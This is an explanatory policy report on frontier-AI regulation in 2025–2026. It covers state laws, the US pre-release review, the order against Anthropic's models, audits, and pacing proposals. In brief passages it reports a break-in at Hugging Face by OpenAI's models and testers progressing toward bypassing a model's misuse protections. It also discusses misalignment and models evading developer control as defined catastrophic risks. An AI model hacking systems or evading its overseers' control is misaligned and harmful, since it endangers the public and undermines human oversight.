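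Defenders also argue that one European law spares companies 27 national ones. This argument is stronger for the systemic-risk tier than for the rest of the Act, because a developer of a general-purpose model deals with a single office in Brussels. National authorities supervise most high-risk uses, and their slow preparations were one reason for the omnibus. Critics, too, have stronger evidence against the high-risk rules than against the systemic-risk tier. Legislators have postponed the high-risk rules and kept the tier.

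## State laws on frontier AI in California, New York and Illinois

California, New York and Illinois regulate frontier AI somewhat as the European Union does, by placing duties on developers whose training compute passes a threshold. They mainly require the largest developers to publish a safety plan, follow it and report serious incidents. California's legislature first passed a much stricter bill, but the governor vetoed it in 2024, which explains much about the laws that followed.

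### The bill that failed

Senate Bill (SB) 1047, by state senator Scott Wiener, would have covered models that took more than 10²⁶ FLOP and over $100 million to train. Before training one, a developer would have had to secure it against theft, write a safety plan and make sure it could shut the model down completely. The developer could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or comparable harm. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists other duties under SB 1047, including yearly outside audits and incident reports within 72 hours. Fines could have reached 10 per cent of the cost of the model's training compute for a first violation and 30 per cent for later ones, or $10 million and $30 million if the compute cost $100 million.

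Developers of open-weight models feared being held responsible for what others did with modified copies, which the developers could not shut down. Late amendments limited the shutdown duty to copies the developer controlled. The AI researcher Andrew Ng argued that the bill should have targeted the misuse of models rather than their development, and that it would discourage open research. The start-up investor Y Combinator and more than 140 start-ups called the compute threshold arbitrary. Other critics expected compliance costs to favour large companies.

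Supporters, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, replied that hardly any start-up spends $100 million training one model. They added that the leading developers had already promised similar safety testing, and that courts could already hold a careless developer liable.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024, warning that "smaller, specialized models may emerge as equally or even more dangerous". Nathan Calvin, who had advised on the bill, thought no regulation could reach such small models. Newsom was right that the bill didn't cover them, but that is a weak reason to leave the largest models unregulated.

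The $100 million threshold was a more serious flaw, because computing keeps getting cheaper. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags*, a 2026 note in the Washington University Law Review, cites a projection that the cost of a 10²⁶ FLOP training run would fall from about $155 million in 2024 to $31 million by 2029. Starting in 2027, state officials could have changed the compute threshold, but they could not have lowered the cost threshold. The bill would not have covered Anthropic's Claude 3.7, a leading model of early 2025, which was reportedly trained with just under 10²⁶ FLOP for a few tens of millions of dollars.

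### Boilers, labels and red flags

The note compares SB 1047 with older safety laws. In 1838 Congress required inspections of steamboat boilers but did not define a safe boiler, so standards varied from place to place. An 1852 law added pressure tests and licences for engineers but left enforcement to local officials. In 1865 the *Sultana*, an overloaded steamboat with a badly repaired boiler, exploded and killed an estimated 1,700 people. Congress created a national inspection service in 1871, which, according to the note, made further major reform unnecessary. The note argues that SB 1047 repeated the mistake of the 1838 law by leaving crucial details for officials to decide later.

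The note also warns against rules that are too strict too early. Britain's Red Flag Act of 1865 required a person with a red flag to walk ahead of every self-propelled vehicle, and set a speed limit of two miles an hour in towns. Parliament wrote it for steam engines of up to 14 tons but kept the flag rule until 1896, when much lighter cars already existed.

These lessons conflict, since the steamboat laws needed more detail and the Red Flag Act had too much. How well people understand the danger may matter more. Congress could require a pressure test in 1852 because engineers knew a good deal about how boilers failed, but nobody has an equally reliable test for a frontier model. The note's third comparison is with the Pure Food and Drug Act of 1906, which required truthful labels but no proof that a medicine was safe. That law resembles California's next attempt more than it resembles SB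 1047.

### What SB 53 requires

After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts whose leaders included the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, who had opposed SB 1047. The group's *California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, published in final form in June 2025, favoured transparency, incident reporting, outside evaluation and protection for whistleblowers. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* suggests that the report gave Wiener the go-ahead to write its findings into a new bill, SB 53. Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after the veto, and it took effect on January 1, 2026.

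AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including any later fine-tuning. A "large frontier developer" is a developer of such a model that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. A laboratory with billions of dollars from investors but little revenue is therefore exempt from most of the duties.

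The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model doing one of the following:

- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack, or what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
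- evading the control of its developer or user

A large developer must publish a framework for managing these risks and comply with it. The framework must explain, among other things, how the developer tests for dangerous capabilities, protects unreleased model weights and manages the risks of using its models internally. When the developer releases a model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of the risks from internal use, normally every three months.

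All frontier developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Only large developers can be fined, up to $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for the fine.

Developers may not punish staff who report a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law. This protection covers only employees responsible for dealing with the risk of critical incidents. In *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, Winshell (2025) traces this limit to late amendments. Other employees can still rely on California's general whistleblower law.

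### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul objected that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) reports that she threatened to veto it or replace its whole text with that of California's law. She signed it in December 2025 after a compromise that adopted much of California's text, and signed the agreed amendments in March 2026.

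Illinois followed on July 6, 2026, with the first state law to require independent audits (Levi, Ridgway et al., *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The table compares SB 53 with the amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (New York State Senate) and the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (Illinois General Assembly).

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
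| Scope | Over 10²⁶ operations; most duties only above $500 million revenue | Same | Same |
| Publish and follow a framework | Yes | Yes, "in detail" | Yes |
| Register with the state | No | Every two years, with a fee | Every year, with a fee |
| Independent audit | No | No | Every year |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
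| Whistleblower protection | Safety staff | None in this law | Safety staff |
| Maximum fine per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Start | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; framework and audits a year later |

New York and Illinois require large developers to register before operating a frontier model in the state. Registration is less demanding than licensing, because a developer has to do little more than list its addresses, owners and contacts and pay its share of the cost of administering the law. A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services can add reporting requirements without new legislation.

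An Illinois auditor must have access to unredacted documents and no financial interest in the developer. The developer may not make payment depend on the result, and it must publish the audit report, with redactions, within 30 days. The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the law and its own framework, so a developer that follows a weak framework could pass. Ninia Linero of the trade group TechNet told legislators, the Daily Herald reported, that auditors would make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards. Lawmakers later clarified the auditors' qualifications and delayed the audit requirement to 2028, which leaves a little over a year to develop standards.

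### What the laws have produced

Only California's law, SB 53, was in force in 2026, and it is hard to show that it changed much. The legislature noted in the bill that the major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily. The law's clearest improvement may be that developers must now publish a safety report on a new model no later than its release. In March 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before publishing a safety report on it.

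The public cannot yet see how many incidents developers have reported, because the reports are confidential. The state's first anonymised summary is due in 2027.

An early dispute showed that whether a company has complied with its framework can depend on the wording. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its framework required for models with strong hacking skills. OpenAI answered that the framework required those safeguards only for models that could also work on their own for long periods.

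In its first big test, SB 53 did not cover the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Wiener called this a mistake. The law counts a loss of control as a critical incident only if it causes death or injury. Amendments had narrowed some categories to incidents "that actually result in harm", according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025). Near misses are often the least harmful way to learn about a danger, so this concession weakened a law meant to inform officials.

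California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation of the incident anyway and subpoenaed OpenAI in September (California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026)). On November 15 he sued the company, accusing it of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards (California Department of Justice's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026)). The case shows that a state can act against a developer, but it is weak evidence for SB 53, given the gap Pho describes.

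### Promises that companies write themselves

John Bailey's *Regulating the Frontier* (American Enterprise Institute, 2026) calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. Bailey describes the three laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. This matches the statutes, though Illinois goes further with its audits. Developers can update their frameworks when testing methods improve, without waiting for a legislature. The extra cost should be modest for companies that already write such documents. Officials also gain knowledge they would need for stricter rules.

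The main objection to these laws is that they bind a company chiefly to promises it writes itself. The company can weaken those promises at any time, provided it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. It may also have reason to promise less, because it could be fined for breaking any specific commitment. A fine of $1 million is small, at 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for a developer just above the $500 million threshold. The EU could fine a company of that size €15 million. If a promised safeguard costs $20 million, the fine alone will not persuade a developer to provide it, though bad publicity or a lawsuit might.

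Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) adds that California has to rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions to discover violations. The group also complains that only the legislature can update the law, although a state department must recommend changes to its definitions each year starting in 2027. Illinois's audits address the first problem, and New York's rulemaking power addresses part of the second. A law combining these provisions with California's would be stronger than any of the three laws alone, but still much less demanding than SB 1047.

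### Fifty states or one Congress

Opponents of state AI laws say they let a few states govern the whole country. A commentary in the Yale Journal on Regulation argues that a developer cannot afford to train separate models for California and everywhere else, so any change one state requires affects all users. In testimony for the 2025 congressional hearing *AI at a Crossroads*, Adam Thierer counted more than 1,000 AI-related bills pending across the country, including over 130 in New York. *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI* (Perault and Ramaswamy, 2025), a paper for the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, argues that many state bills risk violating the Constitution by burdening trade between states. It proposes that Congress govern the national market and states police harmful uses within their borders.

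The constitutional argument is uncertain. In 2023 the Supreme Court upheld a California law that banned the sale of pork from tightly confined pigs, although farmers in other states bore most of the cost. The argument about training is strong against a law that dictates how to build a model, but the three frontier laws mostly require documents. A developer that reports incidents within 72 hours and hires an Illinois auditor will meet most of the requirements of all three. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes them as "substantially harmonized" and in effect a national standard. Most of the 1,000 bills concerned other matters, where conflicting rules could cost much more.

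In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on most state regulation of AI as part of a budget bill, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. On December 11, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Under the order, states with laws the administration considered onerous could also lose some broadband funding. The order called for a federal law to replace such laws, but could not cancel them by itself, since preemption requires an act of Congress or another valid federal rule.

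Hochul signed the RAISE Act about a week later and said that the federal government was lagging behind. State officials' best reply was that Congress had passed no frontier safety law, so striking down the state laws would have left nothing in their place. The New Republic's *Risk Assessment* describes congressional Republicans as still determined to override the states, and federal bills followed in 2026.

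The states have left room for a national rule. California and New York can let developers meet their incident-reporting duties by following a federal standard that is at least as strict. Illinois has a similar provision, but the federal standard must also require audits. California and Illinois also bar their cities from regulating frontier developers separately.

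## The US government's review of new AI models in 2026

While the states were writing their laws, the Trump administration began influencing when new frontier models came out and who could use them first. Congress had passed no law on the subject, and President Trump had opposed AI regulation. Less than 18 months earlier, on his first day back in office (January 20, 2025), he had revoked President Biden's October 2023 order, which had required developers to tell the government about models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP.

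### A voluntary review

The administration changed its approach as models became good at finding flaws in software. In April 2026 Anthropic gave a model called Mythos to a limited group of companies and institutions, warning that this skill made it too risky to distribute widely. Wingrove and Metz (2026) report in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* that about 200 firms had access by early June. OpenAI had a similar programme.

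On June 2, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) prints in full. It told several agencies to develop classified tests of how well AI models can carry out or prevent cyberattacks. The director of the NSA would use the results to decide which were "covered frontier models". The agencies also had 60 days to design a voluntary framework with three steps:

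- A developer could ask the government whether a model it was still developing would be covered.
- It could give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before any other outside partner received it.
- It could choose the "trusted partners" who would get the model next together with the government.

The 30-day limit applies only to the government's review of a model. The order does not limit how long the trusted partners may have it before everyone else does.

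Designation under the order depends on a model's hacking ability, so even a small model could qualify. This addresses Governor Newsom's objection that California's first bill covered only the largest models. But the order would not cover a model that could help someone make a biological weapon if that model was poor at hacking.

The order also states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This does not ban licensing, because another section leaves the agencies' existing powers untouched. The order gives companies no rights they could enforce in court.

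The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the review could miss dangerous models if major developers declined to take part, if officials defined covered models too narrowly, or if 30 days was too short to find the risks. Storing sensitive details about many models on federal computers would also create a target for thieves. In *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* (2026), the legal scholar Heath worried that the order relied on broad executive discretion and bypassed ordinary rulemaking and accountability.

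### The order against Anthropic's models

On June 9, a week after the order, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public. Fable 5 had the same underlying abilities as Mythos 5, a new version of Mythos, but more protections against misuse. It passed questions about cybersecurity and biology to an older model. Anthropic meant Mythos 5 for a smaller group of organisations that defend computer systems.

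On June 12 the Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from both models, effective immediately. American export law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, so the order covered foreign customers in the country and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone, as it explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

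The administration said it feared that hostile users could get around Fable's protections. *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (Wheatley, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had called Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and other officials and told them that Amazon's researchers had used Fable to obtain information that could help in cyberattacks. A tester at Britain's AI Security Institute had also announced "substantial progress" towards a general way around the protections. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, said the White House had first asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the model or withdraw it, and that Amodei had declined.

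Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding and said officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow weakness. It said the US government, the British institute and others had tested Fable's protections for thousands of hours before the launch, and nobody had found a general method for defeating them. It suspected that no developer could yet make a model completely resistant to attack, and argued that applying the government's standard to every developer would essentially halt all new releases.

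The two accounts of the weakness are compatible, since someone can make progress towards a general method without having one. The disagreement was about how large a weakness justifies withdrawing a model, and no rule set that threshold. The executive order was meant to encourage testing before release, but such testing had already taken place and did not prevent the dispute.

Anthropic's argument about the standard is strong if the government meant to withdraw any model with a known weakness. Suppose each team of testers independently has a 30 per cent chance of finding some narrow way round a model's protections. The chance that at least one of ten teams finds one is then 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97 per cent. Under such a standard, the developers that invited the most testing would be the most likely to have their models withdrawn. The administration may have had a higher threshold in mind, but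 the public statements don't show how much the weakness would have helped an attacker.

On June 26 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", a group of more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on June 30, and Anthropic restored access the next day, 19 days after the order. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* reports that Anthropic had added protections to satisfy the government.

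Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reports that Anthropic also agreed to let federal authorities test later frontier models before release. It promised to work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for the severity of weaknesses and a shared plan for responding to them. Such a scale might have settled the June dispute sooner. Bove also notes that Anthropic was preparing to go public, which gave it a reason to avoid another fight with the government.

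### GPT-5.6, customer by customer

Before the first case had ended, two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology, asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved partners. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), the government had never before asked an American AI company to restrict a model ahead of its launch. Stan's *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that officials would be "approving access customer by customer during this preview period".

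OpenAI agreed and described its cooperation as voluntary, according to Fortune (2026). The preview began on June 26 with about 20 partners. In a statement quoted by DW, OpenAI said that this kind of access process should not become "the long-term default". It released the model widely on July 9.

News reports and the White House disagreed about whether the government had approved the release of GPT-5.6. The Next Web's *OpenAI wins US clearance for a broad GPT-5.6 rollout* describes the Commerce Department as signing off on it. A White House official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that "no such permission is required or granted" and that decisions about timing and scope belonged entirely to the companies. The official also said the June 2 order bars mandatory licensing, which overstates the order's text.

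In mid-July CNBC reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that the administration was now dictating which organisations could use the newest models early (reposted as *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). Until then, Anthropic and OpenAI had chosen their own early users. *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) links the change to Gold Eagle, the government's new clearinghouse for software flaws. A White House official again denied that the government approves releases.

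Both could be right, because early access and general release are separate decisions. Later court papers support the reports about early access. In them, the government lists 28 messages to AI companies, dated June 25 to September 17, naming the partners it had cleared to use a covered model before release. The messages continued for ten weeks after GPT-5.6 went on general sale.

The delays were short. Even a full 30-day review would use up only about a seventh of American models' average seven-month lead over Chinese ones. But a longer restriction could have hurt defenders. The security firm Calif used GPT-5.6 Sol to find the first PHP flaw in August, about a month after the general release. If only 20 approved partners had still had the model, that flaw might have stayed hidden for longer, though attackers would also have lacked access. Nobody has published evidence that either restriction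 prevented an attack.

The companies complained more about uncertainty than about delay. PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026) reports that the industry had counted on Trump's hands-off approach, and that some in the industry now missed Biden-style regulation.

### The framework nobody could read

In late July, with the 60-day deadline approaching, companies still didn't know how the review would work, which models it would cover, or whether it was truly voluntary (Hess, 2026, *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models*). On August 3, an official told CBS News that the framework was complete but gave no details (*Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). Officials discussed it with companies the next day. The framework was still not public in September, when CBS News published *White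 House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

Protect Democracy, a group that campaigns against abuses of government power, sued on September 1 to obtain the text. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) sets out the group's case. The group supports rigorous safety tests, but objects that the executive branch was choosing which companies could release products, and which customers could have them, without legislation authorising it to do so. It also fears favouritism, because the administration had already retaliated against an AI company that set limits on how the government could use its technology.

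Twenty-eight organisations wrote to the president on September 9, asking him to publish the framework. They ranged from Americans for Prosperity on the right to the Center for American Progress on the left. In their letter, posted by ARI (2026), they accept that officials might need to keep some parts secret. But they argue that sharing the framework only with the largest companies disadvantages smaller and open-source laboratories, and that Congress needs to see the framework to write a good law. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that the administration had largely left open-source developers out of the preview.

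On October 30 the government told Protect Democracy that it had found 30 relevant records, totaling 60 pages, and would release none of them, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026). The framework is seven pages long. The government argued that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security", and that the names of the trusted partners came from the companies' confidential customer lists. When asked for the framework's legal basis, it pointed to a draft of the executive order from May, which it also withheld.

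Keeping the tests secret makes sense, because developers who knew the questions could train a model to pass without making it safer, and hostile governments could learn which attacks worry American officials most. Secrecy is much harder to justify for the rules about who must apply, how long a review takes and what happens when a company disagrees. The NRC publishes its licensing rules for reactors but keeps the security plans for individual plants secret.

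### When a request works like a licence

In *The Many Open Questions*, published on the legal site Lawfare, Conner (2026) calls the arrangement de facto licensing. Conner points out that the public doesn't know basic facts about the framework, including which models it covers, who has seen it, and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

The label fits because of what a refusal might cost. Suppose that accepting a requested delay costs a company D, that a forced withdrawal would cost it L, and that refusing the request leads to a forced withdrawal with probability *q*. A company that cares only about money will accept the delay when

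D < *q*L

The GPT-5.6 preview lasted 13 days and the shutdown of Anthropic's models lasted 19. If each day of a shutdown costs a company three times as much as a day of delay, because customers already rely on the model, then the loss from a shutdown (L) is 57 when the loss from a delay (D) is 13. The company should agree to a delay whenever it thinks the chance of a forced withdrawal is above 13 ÷ 57, or about 23 per cent. Officials did not need to threaten OpenAI, which received its request less than two weeks after the government had imposed a shutdown on Anthropic, whose chief executive had reportedly turned down a request.

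Defenders of the administration can answer that OpenAI might have agreed anyway, since Anthropic restricted access to Mythos on its own initiative in April. A developer may also welcome the government's help in choosing partners and finding flaws. But there is no public example of a company that declined to take part and suffered no harm. Such an example would make it easier to believe that the scheme is voluntary.

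Congress would probably have to pass a law to make the system formally mandatory. Under the major questions doctrine, an agency needs clear authority from Congress before it regulates a matter of great economic and political importance. Developers could also raise the free-speech argument that Daniel Bernstein used against the encryption rules, though courts sometimes allow a licensing system for speech if it has clear standards and quick review by a judge. A secret framework would be hard to defend on that basis.

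### The Joint Commitment

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a public document, the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, on September 29 after a meeting with Trump. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes a four-point plan that centres on independent audits and internal controls, including controls for monitoring what models can do. The commitment sets deadlines in December 2026 and January 2027.

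It improves on the August framework because the public can read it and it covers how companies control their models as well as who gets them first. Its weakness is that it is only "morally binding" and carries no fines of its own. A company that broke a public promise might still face a claim that it had misled its customers, much as California accuses OpenAI of doing.

*The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), written for the Cato Institute, which generally opposes regulation, calls the commitment in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation but says it leaves important questions open. The nuclear industry's experience suggests one such question, which is whether AI auditors would have enough influence over the companies they audit. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations had influence over badly run plants partly because the Nuclear Regulatory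 Commission could close them. AI auditors would lack that kind of backing unless the companies believed that a bad audit would bring another order like the one in June.

### What an outside reviewer can establish

The value of the audits will depend on what auditors can find out. For example, METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, published *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* in October 2026. Misalignment means that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July, the risk of its models causing a catastrophe in this way was low.

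METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because it thought the models were not yet capable enough to do so much harm. It gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training. This reassurance may not hold for long, because the next model may be more capable. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and was not confident that its own methods would have detected a higher risk.

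The last admission matters most for judging audits. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a model is dangerous, and that reviewers correctly clear 95 per cent of safe models. If they also clear 60 per cent of dangerous ones by mistake, then after a favourable review the chance that the model is dangerous is

(0.1 × 0.6) ÷ (0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.95) = 6.6 per cent

So people have learned rather little from the review. If the reviewers missed only 10 per cent of dangerous models, a favourable review would cut the chance that a model is dangerous to 1.2 per cent. (All these figures are invented.) Auditors should therefore report how likely their methods were to catch a problem, as well as whether they found one.

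METR's review also shows why access matters. Anthropic let METR see examples that were left out of the public version of the report, and these led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Illinois's auditors will also have good access, but mainly to check compliance. METR examined whether the company's conclusion about safety was justified, which is a harder and more useful question.

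### The bills in Congress

Members of Congress have proposed several ways to replace or supplement these arrangements. The table compares three that differ sharply in how far they would go.

| Proposal | What it would do | Main difference from the 2026 review |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025 | Require evaluation of certain AI systems before use, mainly to prevent discrimination | Compulsory, and concerned with decisions such as hiring and lending instead of cyberattacks |
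| Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, discussion draft of June 2026 | Set rules for transparency, risk assessment and security testing of frontier models, and override state law for three years | Public rules that also settle which level of government is in charge |
| SAFE AI Act, under discussion in December 2026 | Give the government power to limit the growth of AI capability | Could restrain development itself, where the review deals with release |

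Other proposals include the MONITOR Act, a Senate draft from September, and the FRONTIER Act of July, which its sponsors have since revised. On December 4 the newsletter Transformer discussed the MONITOR and SAFE AI Acts under the headline *The strongest AI bills yet*.

Preemption is the hardest part of any deal. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, Londono (2026) assesses a framework from Senator Maria Cantwell and argues that a federal law will help consumers and companies only if it replaces the states' rules. State officials can reply that they would be giving up laws already in force for a federal rule of unknown strength.

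A three-year limit is a reasonable compromise in principle, since the states would regain their powers if they found the federal law inadequate. But three years is a long time in AI. If Congress had passed such a law at the end of 2026 and it covered Illinois's audits, they could not have begun until the end of 2029, two years late. The value of the compromise depends largely on whether the federal law imposes duties at least as strong as the state duties it suspends.

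### Improvised control or a statute

The great advantage of improvising is speed. The Commerce Department acted three days after Anthropic released Fable 5. If the model had been as dangerous as officials feared, a three-month process would have been useless. The government also reversed course quickly, lifting its controls within three weeks, whereas Europe took eight years to correct its rule on gene-edited plants. Officials can also update a classified test as models improve, without asking Congress to amend a threshold.

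These advantages are greatest in an emergency. For routine releases, predictability matters more, and a company can't prepare for a review whose rules it hasn't seen. Stern's study of medical devices suggests that unclear requirements can cause delay. Large AI companies can ask officials what they want, but a start-up that has never met those officials may not learn that the review covers its model until it is about to launch.

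Companies' ability to appeal is even weaker. Export-control law exempts the Commerce Department's decisions from the usual requirement to consult the public and from most ordinary court review. A company that agrees to a request has even less to appeal, because officially it made the decision itself. Courts can still restrain the government in some cases. In March the Pentagon declared Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company sought limits on the military's use of its models. In late August a federal judge found that step and related actions "illegal and baseless", according to FedScoop's *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules* (2026). The ruling did not concern the June order, and it came more than five months after the Pentagon's declaration, by which time a frontier model may be out of date.

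That history also makes it hard to tell whether the government treats companies equally. Anthropic faced a binding order and lost all its customers for two models, while OpenAI received a request and kept about 20 partners. One innocent explanation is that Fable was already on sale and Anthropic had declined to withdraw it, while GPT-5.6 had not yet come out. But officials had been feuding with Anthropic for months, and without published criteria nobody can show whether the feud affected the decision. This also harms the government, because even a well-founded order will look like revenge.

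A statute could fix much of this without making the review stricter. It could limit what officials can demand and stop the next president from dropping the review, so it might appeal both to people who fear too much control and to those who fear too little. But Congress might write a poor definition and leave it in place for years, or create a formal licence that officials refuse too readily, as critics say the FDA does.

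Congress could preserve the government's ability to act quickly while adding protections. It could require officials to publish the criteria and deadlines for a review while keeping the test questions secret. It could let the Commerce Department suspend a model at once, but the suspension would lapse after 14 days unless a judge who had seen the classified evidence extended it. Federal judges already review secret evidence when the government asks to wiretap suspected spies. Under such a rule, the order of June 12 would have needed a judge's approval to stay in force past June 26, the day the department began to relax it.

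## Proposals to limit the pace of AI development

The government's reviews in 2026 covered models that companies had already trained. By late 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI were also proposing limits on how quickly companies should develop more capable models. Under such limits, development would continue but pause at certain points to let safety work catch up.

### Between a halt and a race

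In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit group, published an open letter asking every laboratory to pause training models more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it, but no leading developer paused. In October 2025 the institute published a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms people at nearly all mental tasks. The prohibition would last until scientists broadly agreed that such AI could be safe and controllable, and the public strongly supported building it.

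A six-month pause could have ended before anyone had learned enough, and the conditions for lifting the prohibition might never be met. Supporters of pacing want shorter delays, each tied to particular safety work. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls a halt "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and the benefits are so large. But he thinks developers must now slow down enough to proceed safely.

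### What Anthropic and OpenAI proposed

Anthropic has delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reports that no accident prompted the delay and that Anthropic will extend it if its work on security and alignment falls short. The company has also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve, and is moving more than 100 technical staff from capability research to safety.

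Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on improving later models. The aim is to keep people in charge as AI models do more of the work of building their successors. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, calls the wait an experiment and would like Congress to require every company to wait longer, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first.

The law Amodei proposes would also require risk assessments, outside testing, and independent evaluators inside each company with roughly the same access as an employee. The government could block a model's release or internal use, but only through a defined process that avoids "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". Critics saw the June order against Anthropic's own models as such a call. According to *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei would let states go further in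 most areas and would not let a company escape liability by showing that it had obeyed the law.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, published their own proposal on the same day, November 30, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want laboratories to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A laboratory could pass each limit only after showing that it had adequate safeguards, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people became more capable. They wrote that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a laboratory that broke it.

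Either company could drop its plans at any time. The SAFE AI Act, which members of Congress were discussing in December, would make pacing compulsory by letting the government limit the growth of AI capability. Officials would then need a way to measure capability, which is the part of pacing that OpenAI has worked out in the most detail.

### Perplexity as a yardstick

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggests using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text it has not seen. If *p*₁ is the probability that the model gave to the first token (word fragment) that actually appeared, *p*₂ the probability it gave to the second, and so on for *N* tokens, then

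loss = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*_N) ÷ *N*

perplexity = e^loss

Suppose a model gives the four tokens of a short phrase probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4. Its loss is 1.39 and its perplexity is 4, so on average it is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. Better models have lower perplexity, so a limit on capability would set a minimum perplexity.

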